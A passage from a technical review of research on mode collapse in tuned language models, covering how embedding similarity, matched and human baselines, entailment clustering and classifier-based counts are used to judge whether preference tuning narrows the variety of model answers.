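| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% | shadow |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% | map |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% | compass |

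A base model can give narrow answers without any tuning by the researchers. But fine-tuning changed Llama's most common image for three of the five topics. It also moved the comparison of time to a thief, which had formed one of the two groups for time, down to sixth place. Olmo 3 seems to have changed as well. Its base model most often compared time to a thief, while the published sample answers from the three tuned versions of the same size all compare it to a river. So the base model's most common answer does not determine which answer will dominate after tuning.

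The examples in the prompt also affect the answers. When the prompt gave Llama's base model three other famous metaphors, 82% of its answers compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. When the examples were less conventional metaphors involving a library, a garden and a kettle, only 27% compared time to a river and 2% to a thief, and the rest used 26 different images. Clichéd examples make a clichéd answer more likely, so the assistant prompt, which includes no examples, is better evidence of a preference.

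Even with that prompt, the preference may not have come from human writing, because text from chat assistants is now common on the web and a base model can learn from it. Fortier and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen3, which needed the least guidance to give similar answers. If they are right, the base model learned some of its apparently natural preference from the output of an earlier tuned model.

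### Tracing the lighthouse keeper

Searching the training data is another way to look for the source of a repeated answer. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five plain requests, such as "Write a story," to collect 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, the developer of Olmo. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of 11. About half mentioned a lighthouse, 48% a keeper and 27% someone called Elias. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

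They then compared the frequency of these words with their frequency in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the fiction from Olmo 3's public training data. They used a classifier to identify the fiction in the training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Model stories | Contemporary novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
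| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are far more common in the tuning data than in novels or the pretraining data, so tuning is a plausible source. The case is weaker for the lighthouse, which is only about twice as common in the tuning stories as in novels. The rates in the models' own stories are far higher than in any of these sources. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the tuning data contained any of the 11 words, which include ordinary ones such as "mayor" and "baker".

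The share of stories with one of the words rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This would fit the amplification of small reward differences described in the previous section. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, without having tested it, that tuning steers models away from stories with copyrighted characters or adult content, which are common in the tuning data, and towards the harmless stories that remain.

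The data leave several gaps. The DPO count covers only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, DPO would not train the model to favour lighthouses. Only Olmo's training data is public, so the other three models may have learned the words elsewhere. The study also did not sample stories from Olmo 3's base model or from the versions after SFT and DPO. Sampling from each would show at which stage Elias appears, and retraining without the 3,053 stories would show whether they cause it.

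### Latent or introduced

Part of the disagreement between Karouzos and Fortier comes from the word "latent". A base model has learned from many kinds of text, and each kind may have its own narrow range of answers. Suppose there are five equally common kinds, and each uses its own favourite metaphor for time in 80% of cases and each of the other four kinds' favourites in 5%. If the prompt does not indicate which kind of text to write, all five metaphors are equally likely and the effective number of metaphors is 5. If the prompt or the training fixes one kind, the effective number falls to 2.2.

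In this example, the preference for each metaphor existed before tuning, as Fortier and colleagues argue. But tuning still causes the loss of variety, because it makes the model answer with the same kind of text every time. If a prompt draws narrow answers from a base model, that shows the model can give them but doesn't show that it would by default.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, found evidence that format can select a narrower range of answers in this way. They compared answers from the same tuned models with and without a chat template, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Removing the template increased variety in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, the average embedding distance between continuations of short stories rose from 0.39 to 0.56. Since the weights were the same,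 the narrow range was partly a response to the format. Without a template, though, a tuned model may also stray from the task, which adds variety of little use. If the tuned model gets a template and the base model does not, the measured drop in variety between stages combines the effects of the template and training.

Two other studies give the latent reading some support. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reported that base models could produce answers that resembled a tuned model's answers as closely as the tuned model's answers resembled each other. But the prompts included examples and rough hints about the content, so the base model did not have to choose that content itself. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes a search through 100 opening texts for the one that brings a base model's answers closest to the answers after SFT. A match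 found in one model family also predicted the SFT answers of another, which is hard to explain by chance. But choosing the best of 100 openings makes a good match easier to find, and the method did not find a match for one-word metaphors about time.

When models choose random numbers, some of the narrowing is already present in the base model and some appears only after tuning. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 base models with their tuned versions. The base models already chose the endpoints of a range less often than other numbers, and the tuned models almost never chose them. Only the tuned models avoided round numbers. Their favourite numbers differed between models and could not be predicted from their base models, much like the changes in Llama's favourite metaphors.

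Findings agree more closely on the training stage at which the narrowing appears. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked models for single words, such as the name of a tree, and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. In three model families with public intermediate versions, SFT produced the largest shift towards the answers that other models give, and later stages changed little. This fits the results on open-ended tasks in both main studies, though DPO clearly had more effect on Tülu 3's longer answers.

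Word frequency in ordinary text does not explain which answer is most common. Parikh found that the most common answer was also the most frequent word in general English in only 14 of 96 categories, and Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in pretraining data alone did not predict the favoured metaphors. A base model can therefore have a preference that does not simply reflect how often words appear in its training data.

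A more decisive experiment would fine-tune one base model on several datasets that have the same prompts, format and number of examples but differ in how varied their answers are. The main cause of the narrowing would be the tuning data if more varied data led to more varied answers, or the base model's preferences if the model returned to rivers anyway. Karouzos and colleagues list direct tests of data composition as future work.

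## How similar answers to one prompt should be expected to be

A tuned model's answers to one prompt often have a mean similarity near 0.8. Even varied answers would be fairly similar, because they share a topic and usually a format. A high score is therefore evidence of mode collapse only if it exceeds the similarity of varied answers to the same prompt.

### Answers to unrelated prompts

Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots. One model's answers to one prompt had a mean similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in about 44%. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Some were identical; for example, two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a page about success, wealth and self-help.

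Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random across prompts and found similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement and got a median of 0.11, with about 0.05% of pairs above 0.8. Compared with these figures, an average of 0.8 looks extremely high.

But any writer who keeps to the prompt will produce answers that are more similar to each other than the random pairs are, however original the ideas. One of the random pairs might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and a description of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen, which have no topic, vocabulary or format in common. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the 0.1–0.2 range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

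### Answers that express different ideas

A fairer comparison uses answers that share everything except the idea, such as one metaphor about a river and one about a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues built this matched baseline from the original answers of 43 models, which Jiang's team had shared with them. They identified different ideas in two ways:

- They clustered the embeddings of the answers to each of 50 prompts with HDBSCAN, then compared answers in different clusters. If HDBSCAN found fewer than three clusters or more than ten, or labelled over half the answers as noise, they used spectral clustering to split the answers into five groups.
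- They had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assign each answer to one core idea. It worked from the text alone and was not one of the 43 models.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
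| Same prompt and model, any ideas | not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of min-p sampling, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. They set the fraction to 0.1 and raised the temperature to 2.0 to encourage variety. Their averages were even higher with ordinary sampling.

The clustering baseline is the less reliable of the two. HDBSCAN failed on 34 of the 50 prompts, and a forced split into five groups can separate answers that share an idea. Those pairs then count as different, which raises the baseline. Using three or eight groups moved the median only slightly, to 0.715 or 0.728, but any fixed number of groups has the same weakness. The clusters also come from the same embeddings whose similarity the baseline is meant to measure. The labels avoid this circularity, so 20% is probably the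 better estimate, although it covers fewer prompts and still depends on how finely the labelling model distinguished ideas.

Both methods show that 0.7 is a poor threshold, since more than half of the pairs with different ideas exceed it. No single threshold would work well for every prompt, because the typical similarity between labelled ideas ranged from 0.33 for one prompt to 0.81 for another. An average of 0.75 would be far above the typical value for the first prompt but slightly below it for the second.

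Similarity also doesn't reliably show whether two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with the labels and found a median AUC of 0.727, which means that a random pair of answers with the same idea is more similar than a random pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What remains of the effect

Pairs of answers from Jiang and colleagues' experiment exceed a similarity of 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters, and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labelled ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this difference is real but argue that it is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

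Some difference is to be expected even without mode collapse. Jiang's pairs include answers that share an idea, while the baseline excludes them by design. Fifty people who wrote metaphors about time would also produce some pairs of rivers. The useful question is how many pairs must share an idea to account for the 61.2%. Let *q* be the share of pairs with the same idea and *s* the fraction of those pairs that exceed 0.8. If 20% of the remaining pairs exceed 0.8, then

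0.612 = qs + 0.20(1 − q)

Since *s* cannot be greater than 1, *q* must be at least 0.412 / 0.80, or 52%. With the clustering baseline of 32%, the minimum is 43%. For comparison, about half the pairs share an idea in the invented Pool A, which has two equal groups, and in Pool B, which has a dominant group and a tail. If the baseline applies, the models were repeating a few ideas quite heavily.

The baseline may not apply exactly, because both answers in each of Jiang's pairs come from the same model, whereas most baseline pairs presumably come from two different models. One model's answers share habits of length and phrasing, which could raise their similarity above 0.8 even when their ideas differ. Fewer shared ideas would then be needed to explain the result.

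The paper's text describes the 61.2% as a share of response pairs, but the accompanying chart appears to group prompts by the average similarity of their answers. If the figure is a share of prompts, it should be compared with the share of prompts whose baseline exceeds 0.8. That share was 22% with clustering and 7% with labels, although the 7% is only one prompt out of 15. This comparison would make the remaining effect larger.

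A more basic problem is that the baseline is made of model answers. If models share a style that makes all their answers more alike, the baseline includes that effect and so hides it. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in answers to unrelated prompts. The median similarity was 0.111 when both answers came from one model and 0.109 when they came from different models, so style adds almost nothing when the topics differ. It could still matter when the topic is the same. The baseline may also be too high because it includes only ideas that appeared in model answers, and a person might have compared time to something much further from both rivers and thieves.

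Another kind of matched baseline uses different prompts that resemble each other. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, studied 51,240 stories that five models had written from 10,248 prompts. Instead of embedding the stories, he compared 213 coded features, such as the order of events and the way the conflict ends. For each prompt, he measured the distance between stories by two different models, then the distance between one model's story and the other model's stories for the three most similar prompts. The index of convergence is

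(D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

where D_same is the average distance for the same prompt and D_matched the average for similar prompts. The result was 0.409, so stories from the same prompt were about 41% closer than stories from similar prompts.

Some of that convergence must come from the details of each prompt. Sedaghat Payam tried to remove this effect by leaving out the features most closely related to the prompt, and the index barely changed, at 0.406. But this removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt, so it was a weak test. Two people writing from the same detailed prompt would probably also produce stories closer to each other than the baseline, and the study has no such human pairs for comparison.

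### How many models share the most similar answers

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the answers of different models overlap. For each prompt, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and selected the 50 that were most similar to one another. Those 50 came from about 8 different models on average, and from over 10 for some prompts.

If every model had its own separate region of answers, all 50 would come from one model and the count would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the count for the opposite extreme, where the answers don't depend on which model wrote them. The 50 would then resemble a random draw from the pool. The chance that such a draw misses a given model is the number of ways to choose 50 answers from the other models' 1,200, divided by the number of ways to choose 50 from all 1,250. This is about 12.5%, so the expected count for the 25 models is 25 × 0.875,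 or 21.9.

The observed count of 8 rules out complete separation, but it is closer to separation than to full mixing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that 21.9 is only a rough guide, because the most similar answers are not chosen at random. They also note that the count for 25 authors with varied ideas is unknown, so 8 could be high or normal.

The count also depends heavily on the most repetitive model. If 24 models gave exactly the same range of answers and another model repeated one sentence 50 times, those 50 copies would be the most similar set. The count would then be 1, even though the other 24 models overlapped almost completely.

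Rao's *Q* measures diversity more completely because it uses every answer. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own set of metaphors from 15 newer models, *Q* averaged 0.191 within models and 0.341 for the pooled answers across the twelve topics. The difference of 0.150, or 44% of the total, is due to differences between models. It would be close to zero if the models' answers were fully mixed. The models were therefore far from interchangeable, but their answers may have differed in format and length as well as ideas. For example, some models often listed several metaphors, while others gave only one.

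Results for another task suggest more overlap. In an experiment in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), models proposed new hypotheses based on research papers. With the same encoder that Jiang's team used, hypotheses from one model for the same paper had a mean similarity of 0.72 in one collection of papers and 0.76 in another. For models from different companies, the figures were 0.64 and 0.69, so switching to another company's model added little variety. Even 0.64 is not necessarily high for this task, since hypotheses about one paper have to share much of its vocabulary, and a matched baseline for these prompts might be just as high.

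### Human answers to the same prompts

Human answers are the most relevant baseline, because the concern is that model answers will replace more varied human ones. They also show whether an answer is common only among models. The comparison of time to a river goes back to Heraclitus, so models that often use it could be accurately reflecting human writing. Even identical answers don't prove collapse, since many people asked to complete "as busy as a" would give the same word, as Schaeffer and colleagues note.

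Davey, Adelöw and colleagues made this comparison in 13 languages in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026). From OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, they selected 30 prompts in each language that had at least three human replies. Most prompts had about three, each by a different person. They then drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. They used the same sampling settings and main encoder as Jiang's team, and checked the result for single models with two other encoders.

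| Encoder | Same model, sampled again | Different models | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | not reported | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.866 | not reported | 0.666 |

Human answers to one prompt are far more similar than answers to unrelated prompts. If unrelated answers have a similarity of about 0.11 here too, roughly three quarters of the rise from 0.11 to 0.857 also occurs among people. The human average is still lower than the 0.70–0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers with different ideas, even though some of the human answers must have shared an idea. A common style may therefore raise the baseline similarity of model answers, but the prompts and languages differed, so this comparison is not a clean test.

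Davey and colleagues report two gaps between models and people. The larger, 0.200, comes from comparing one model's repeated answers with answers from different people. It appeared in all 13 languages, ranging from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian. The researchers defend the comparison on practical grounds, since many users consult the same model but would otherwise hear from many people. It is, however, an unfair measure of how narrow models are, because one person who answered the same question 50 times would also repeat themselves.

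The smaller gap, 0.093, compares different models with different people and is the fairer measure. Its 95% interval runs from 0.078 to 0.108, so the gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts. Model answers were closer together than human answers in every language except Basque, where the human answers were closer. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 had a higher average similarity than the human pairs. The other eight all included one of the two smallest models, which often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English. Incoherence makes answers look varied, which may partly explain the Basque result, since Basque was one of the languages the models handled worst.

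Having only three human answers per prompt makes each prompt's human average noisy but does not bias it. Length is a bigger concern because longer answers can look more alike. Model answers averaged 2,337 characters, compared with 585 for human answers. Five of the Qwen models also wrote out their reasoning, which the researchers left in the text they embedded.

To check the effect of length, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to its first 500 characters. With BGE-M3, the gap for a single model fell only from 0.143 to 0.134, which suggests that length explains little of it. But the cut shortened 80% of the model answers and 38% of the human ones, so it often compared the opening of a model's answer with a complete human answer, and model openings may be unusually uniform. The researchers also did not apply the cut, or the other encoders, to the comparison between different models and different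 people, which is the fairer of the two.

### Creativity tests with a fixed format

Short answers in a fixed format reduce the problem of length. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave people and models three standard creativity tests:

- The Alternative Uses Test asks for creative uses of an object. The researchers used a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants.
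- Forward Flow gives a starting word, such as "candle" or "bear", and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each the next that comes to mind.
- The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

The human group was 102 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All were fluent in English, and about half were under 35. The researchers collected answers from 22 models but used only seven, each from a different developer, in the main statistical tests, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity.

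For each test item, they joined each participant's answers into a single string, embedded it, and calculated the cosine distance for every pair of people and every pair of models. People and models are therefore compared on the same task in the same format, and the distances measure how much participants differ from one another rather than how varied each participant's own list is.

Models did as well as people or better on the originality of individual answers, but their answers were much more similar to each other than the human answers were. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers. Instructions that encouraged creativity made the models' answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than the human answers. A model can therefore score well on a creativity test with answers that many other models would also give.

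The comparison still has limits. Seven models form only 21 pairs, compared with 5,151 for 102 people, although several objects and starting words provide more data. Because each list is embedded as a single vector, a high similarity could mean that two models listed the same five uses for a fork or different uses of the same general kind. A task that explicitly rewards unusual answers also may not be a good guide to how people and models would respond to an ordinary request for a motto or a story.

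### Human answers that models may have written

Paid participants can copy a question into a chatbot and submit its answer as their own. If half the submissions in a human pool came from models, about a quarter of all pairs would contain two model answers, and about half would contain one model answer and one human answer. The pool would probably look more uniform than real human writing, so the study would underestimate the gap between people and models. A study that found no gap would be especially hard to interpret.

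Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of crowdsourced answers to three prompts as a human baseline, but they left the results out because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

Wenger and Kenett started with 114 participants and removed 12 who had finished in under five minutes or failed attention checks. They also read through the answers, though a good model answer to a test of this kind may be impossible to recognise. They then repeated the analysis with public data from earlier studies, which had tested people in person before chatbots were widely available. These answers may have been in the models' training data, which could make the models' answers more like the human ones. But this cannot change how similar the human answers are to each other, so the older data are a good safeguard against contamination.

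The volunteers' replies in OpenAssistant2 have no such safeguard. If models wrote some of them, the gaps that Davey and colleagues measured are most likely smaller than the true gaps. The older human answers are the least likely to have come from models, but they cover only standard creativity tests, which are quite unlike the everyday prompts in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

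## Whether embedding measures agree with human judgments of difference

Most studies that compare models with people, or one training stage with another, assume that answers with distant embeddings would also seem different to a reader. Human ratings only partly support this assumption. Some researchers therefore group answers without using embedding distance, which gives an independent check on the claim that tuned models give a narrower range of answers.

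### Answers written to be similar or different

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowd workers to create sets of answers with a known level of variety. Each worker read a prompt and wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure. The worker then picked one of the five and rephrased it five times, keeping the content but changing the words. For a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, the varied set included "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?", while the other set contained five versions of "not much".

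The workers did this for three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word opening. For each task, the researchers collected 200 sets, half of each kind. They then found the cut-off on each measure that best separated the two kinds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word sequences | 77% | 67% | 68% |
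| Average cosine similarity, Sentence-BERT | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Average rating by ten other people | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Sentence-BERT did much better than counting word sequences and came close to the human raters on replies. But sets with varied content also tend to have varied wording, so an embedding measure could succeed partly by detecting differences in wording. To control for this, Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets and selected about half of them so that the share of distinct word sequences did not correlate with the content label. All the measures based on neural networks did substantially worse on this subset. For replies, Sentence-BERT was the best of them, with a rank correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.7 for human ratings. Embeddings therefore detect differences in content, but their scores on the full collection overstate how well they do it.

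Human ratings are also imperfect. In a pilot, people rated varied sets as less diverse if the answers were poor, so the researchers told later raters to judge quality separately and ignore it when rating diversity. Raters also had trouble separating form from content. When they were asked only about the form of the replies, their ratings still had a correlation of 0.56 with the content label, even though form was meant to be equally varied in both kinds of set.

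*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) also points out that the paraphrased answers tend to be specific, dramatic and harder for a language model to predict, so the two kinds of set differ in more than variety. The task is also easier than analysing a response pool. It contrasts five paraphrases with five answers that someone deliberately made unlike each other, whereas many answers in a response pool fall between these extremes.

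### Human ratings of model answers

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested embeddings on answers from models. They took 90 pairs of answers to the same prompts from Jiang and colleagues' data, and edited some to vary the form while keeping the content. Three people rated each pair's overall similarity from 1 to 5. In a second round, three people rated similarity in meaning and in form separately.

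The cosine similarity of whole answers had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the human ratings of meaning. A measure that used the same encoder but matched sentences between the two answers reached 0.606. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure shared wording, reached 0.538 and 0.525. With only 90 pairs, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.2 to 0.6 for whole answers and 0.45 to 0.7 for matched sentences, so the order of the measures is uncertain. Even a correlation of 0.6 for whole answers would be far from close agreement.

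Shared wording indicated shared meaning fairly well here but poorly in Tevet and Berant's test, probably because their workers were told to vary their words even when they repeated an idea. Models have no such instruction, and they often repeat the wording along with the idea.

The overall ratings depended mostly on meaning, but form also had an effect. Embedding similarity correlated only weakly with the ratings of form (0.140). Those ratings depended most on whether both answers used lists (0.590) and how much they differed in length (0.412). One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. A threshold of 0.8 would have counted these answers as near-repeats.

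The researchers then compared answers from 18 models to 279 prompts, using 25 measures. The average embedding distance was 0.101 between answers from the same model, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.895 between random pairs, which mostly answer different prompts. They combined these distances into a score of (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or 0.905. A score of 1 would mean that answers from different models are as similar as answers from the same model. The score for BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, was 0.341, and the researchers concluded that models say similar things in different words.

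That conclusion depends on the random pairs, an unmatched baseline of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Answers to unrelated prompts have very large embedding distances, so any two answers to the same prompt score near 1. Without the baseline, the results support the opposite conclusion. Embedding distances are 74% larger between models than within them, while BLEU distances are only 12% larger, although BLEU distances are already close to their maximum.

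The choice of measure can also reverse a trend. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five open-weight families released between 2024 and 2026. The embedding distance between different models fell by 10.0% over that period, but the distance based on matching sentences rose by 9.6%. The evidence that each model's own answers grew more alike is stronger, because 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly moved in that direction. The models also differed in size and architecture from year to year, so training may not be the only reason for these changes.

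### How topic, style and length affect cosine similarity

Dimensions with large values dominate cosine similarity. Suppose one dimension of an encoder mostly reflects format, with a value of 2 for lists and 1 for ordinary prose, and the remaining dimensions form a vector of length 1. Two lists that express different ideas, with a similarity of 0.5 on the remaining dimensions, have an overall similarity of (0.5 + 4) / 5, or 0.90. A list and a paragraph that express the same idea, with a similarity of 0.8 on the remaining dimensions, have an overall similarity of (0.8 + 2) / √(5 × 2), or 0.89. The two lists score as slightly more similar because they share a format.

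A dimension can also have the same large value for every text. If that value were 2 in this example, the order of the pairs would not change, but similarities between 0 and 1 on the other dimensions would rise to between 0.8 and 1 overall. This crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions is called anisotropy. Su and colleagues mention it as a possible reason why diversity measures did worse on Wikipedia sentences than on simulated vectors.

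Answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of only 0.11 with the encoder that Jiang and colleagues used, so its embeddings do not seem to share a strong common direction. Within a single response pool, however, the shared topic has much the same effect as a common direction would.

Across 500 pairs of answers, Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with sentence matching, BLEU and ROUGE-L, at about 0.53 with similarity in grammar, and at only 0.075 with similarity in length. This suggests that length is rarely the main influence, but it can still distort the result for an unusual model. In a pilot for Parikh's one-word census, Ernie 4.5 was the clearest outlier in content by an embedding measure, but when he inspected the answers, he found that the distance came from verbosity and formatting. The model gave fairly conventional answers when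 limited to one word.

The encoder also affects which kinds of variety a measure detects. Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance was poor at detecting both the number of topics and how evenly sentences were spread across them when the encoder was MiniLM. With Qwen3 it was reasonable at both, and with E5 it was good at detecting evenness but poor at detecting the number. An encoder trained to recognise writing style could not detect differences in topic. The benchmark used Wikipedia topics as the correct answer instead of human ratings. In a check of 750 sentences, about 18% were not really about their topic. The benchmark can show that encoders disagree, but not which one comes closest to a reader's judgment of how different two metaphors are.

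### Grouping answers that entail each other

An alternative to measuring embedding distance is to check whether two answers imply each other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced this approach to measure how uncertain a language model is. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those that imply each other, and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares, called semantic entropy. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" belong in one group. "Paris is the capital and largest city of France" goes in a separate group because it implies the other two, but they don't imply it.

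A separate model classifies whether one answer entails another. The software compares each new answer with the existing groups and starts a new group if none match. The order of the answers can affect the groups, because the model may match A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

Semantic entropy also needs the correct group weights. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) reports that the original estimator averages equally over the groups, wrongly assuming that they were drawn in proportion to their probabilities. For two groups with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.33, but an equal average gives 1.20, which corresponds to an effective number of 3.3 groups. A common alternative, described in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), avoids this problem by using the proportion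 of answers in each group.

Clustering by entailment is not clearly better than clustering embeddings at reproducing human groupings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared both methods' clusters with a human annotator's groups. Across several measures of agreement, two versions of entailment clustering scored between 0.61 and 0.89, and DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm related to HDBSCAN, scored between 0.60 and 0.88 on the embeddings.

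A strict test of entailment also suits short factual answers better than creative ones. If ten biographies of Grace Hopper each include one detail that the others leave out, no two of them entail each other, and the method finds ten groups, so it would overestimate variety in long responses. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a graded version, kernel language entropy, which gives each pair of answers a weight instead of a yes-or-no decision and so can distinguish related but not equivalent answers from unrelated ones. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops the entailment model and groups answers by their embeddings, so it would not be an independent check on the embedding results.

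Semantic entropy was designed to detect uncertainty, and these papers do not establish whether preference tuning reduces the number of distinct meanings in a model's responses. The closest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who used a logical measure and found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF, but they applied it only to summaries.

### A classifier trained on human judgments

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, trained a classifier on human judgments of whether answers are equivalent. To train it, they annotated 1,100 pairs of answers from a diverse set of models, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses the benchmark. The classifier sorts a model's answers into groups of functionally equivalent answers, and the main score is the number of groups in a fixed number of answers. The 100 hand-picked prompts include requests for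 a random choice, such as the roll of an imaginary 20-sided die, and factual questions with many correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 leading models and found that they produced significantly less variety than human writers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. The comparison with people does not show how much of the gap comes from preference tuning, because measuring that would require comparing the same model before and after tuning.

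Khoriaty and colleagues note that the classifier is 79% accurate, and errors on individual pairs can greatly change the number of groups. If the software compared each new answer with one member of every existing group, and each comparison had an independent 21% chance of being wrong, ten equivalent answers would form about 2 groups on average, and ten different answers would form only about 5. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows how a classifier could make varied and repetitive models look more alike. It could also favour one model if it makes more mistakes on that model's style.

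Khoriaty and colleagues used the same 100 prompts, along with 200 others, to compare stages of training. Their measure uses a base model instead of embeddings or a classifier. They give the model the answers to a prompt one after another and calculate how surprising the last answer is, in bits per byte, given the earlier ones. They multiply this by a measure of how plausible each answer is on its own, so that random text does not count as varied.

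This measure separated the two kinds of set with 84.6% accuracy on Tevet and Berant's three-word openings, compared with 89.7% for Sentence-BERT. For Olmo 2 7B, the score fell at every step from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR, which supports the claim that tuned models give a narrower range of answers. But the score depends on the model used to compute it. In one artificial test, several kinds of scrambled answer scored higher than several kinds of coherent answer with Qwen2.5-3B but lower with GPT-2.

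### Counting concepts in a population

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked whether a model can reproduce the differences between people. They treated each new prompt or sample as a simulated person and compared groups of these simulated people with earlier data from human participants. They planned to test five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In most pairs, both models had been fine-tuned, but only one had also been "aligned", that is, trained on human or AI preferences.

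In one experiment, each simulated person named a colour for a word, twice. The researchers measured how far apart the colours were on a scale that reflects human vision, both within each person's answers and between people. The diversity score is the average of

|difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

The score is near zero if people disagree with one another no more than they disagree with themselves, even if their colours vary widely. Human participants averaged 15.82 across 199 words, and every model scored lower. Alignment lowered the score by a further 0.495 on average, which was statistically significant but only about 3% of the human score.

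The other experiment counted concepts of ten animals and ten American politicians. Participants answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. For each animal, they compared every pair of the other nine, which gives 36 answers. They did the same for the politicians. Two people who consistently disagree about what resembles a finch may have different concepts of a finch.

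The researchers used a Chinese restaurant process, so they didn't need to choose the number of concepts in advance. The process is named after a story in which customers enter a restaurant one at a time and choose a table. If *n* customers are seated, the next one joins a table of *m* people with probability *m* / (*n* + α) and starts a new table with probability α / (*n* + α). A higher α makes new tables more likely. If α is 1 and nine customers are seated at tables of 6 and 3, the tenth joins the larger table with probability 0.6, joins the smaller one with probability 0.3 and starts a new one with probability 0.1.

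In the experiment, customers are people and tables are concepts. Seating also depends on how well a person's 36 answers match those of the people already at a table. The software repeatedly removes one person and seats them again, which produces many plausible arrangements. The proportion of arrangements with more than one table estimates the probability that the population has more than one concept. Like BIC, this method can select a single group.

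For people, the average probability of more than one concept was 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. Most models scored much lower, and only a few non-aligned ones reached the human level. Alignment lowered the probability by 0.079 on average, although the Gemma models did not follow this pattern. Unlike people, the models did not show more variety for politicians than for animals.

The models scored low even though their simulated people agreed with each other about as often as humans did, or less. Two randomly chosen humans gave matching judgments about half the time. The simulated people's disagreements didn't form consistent patterns, so the method treated them as noise. Mean pairwise distance would have counted the same disagreements as diversity.

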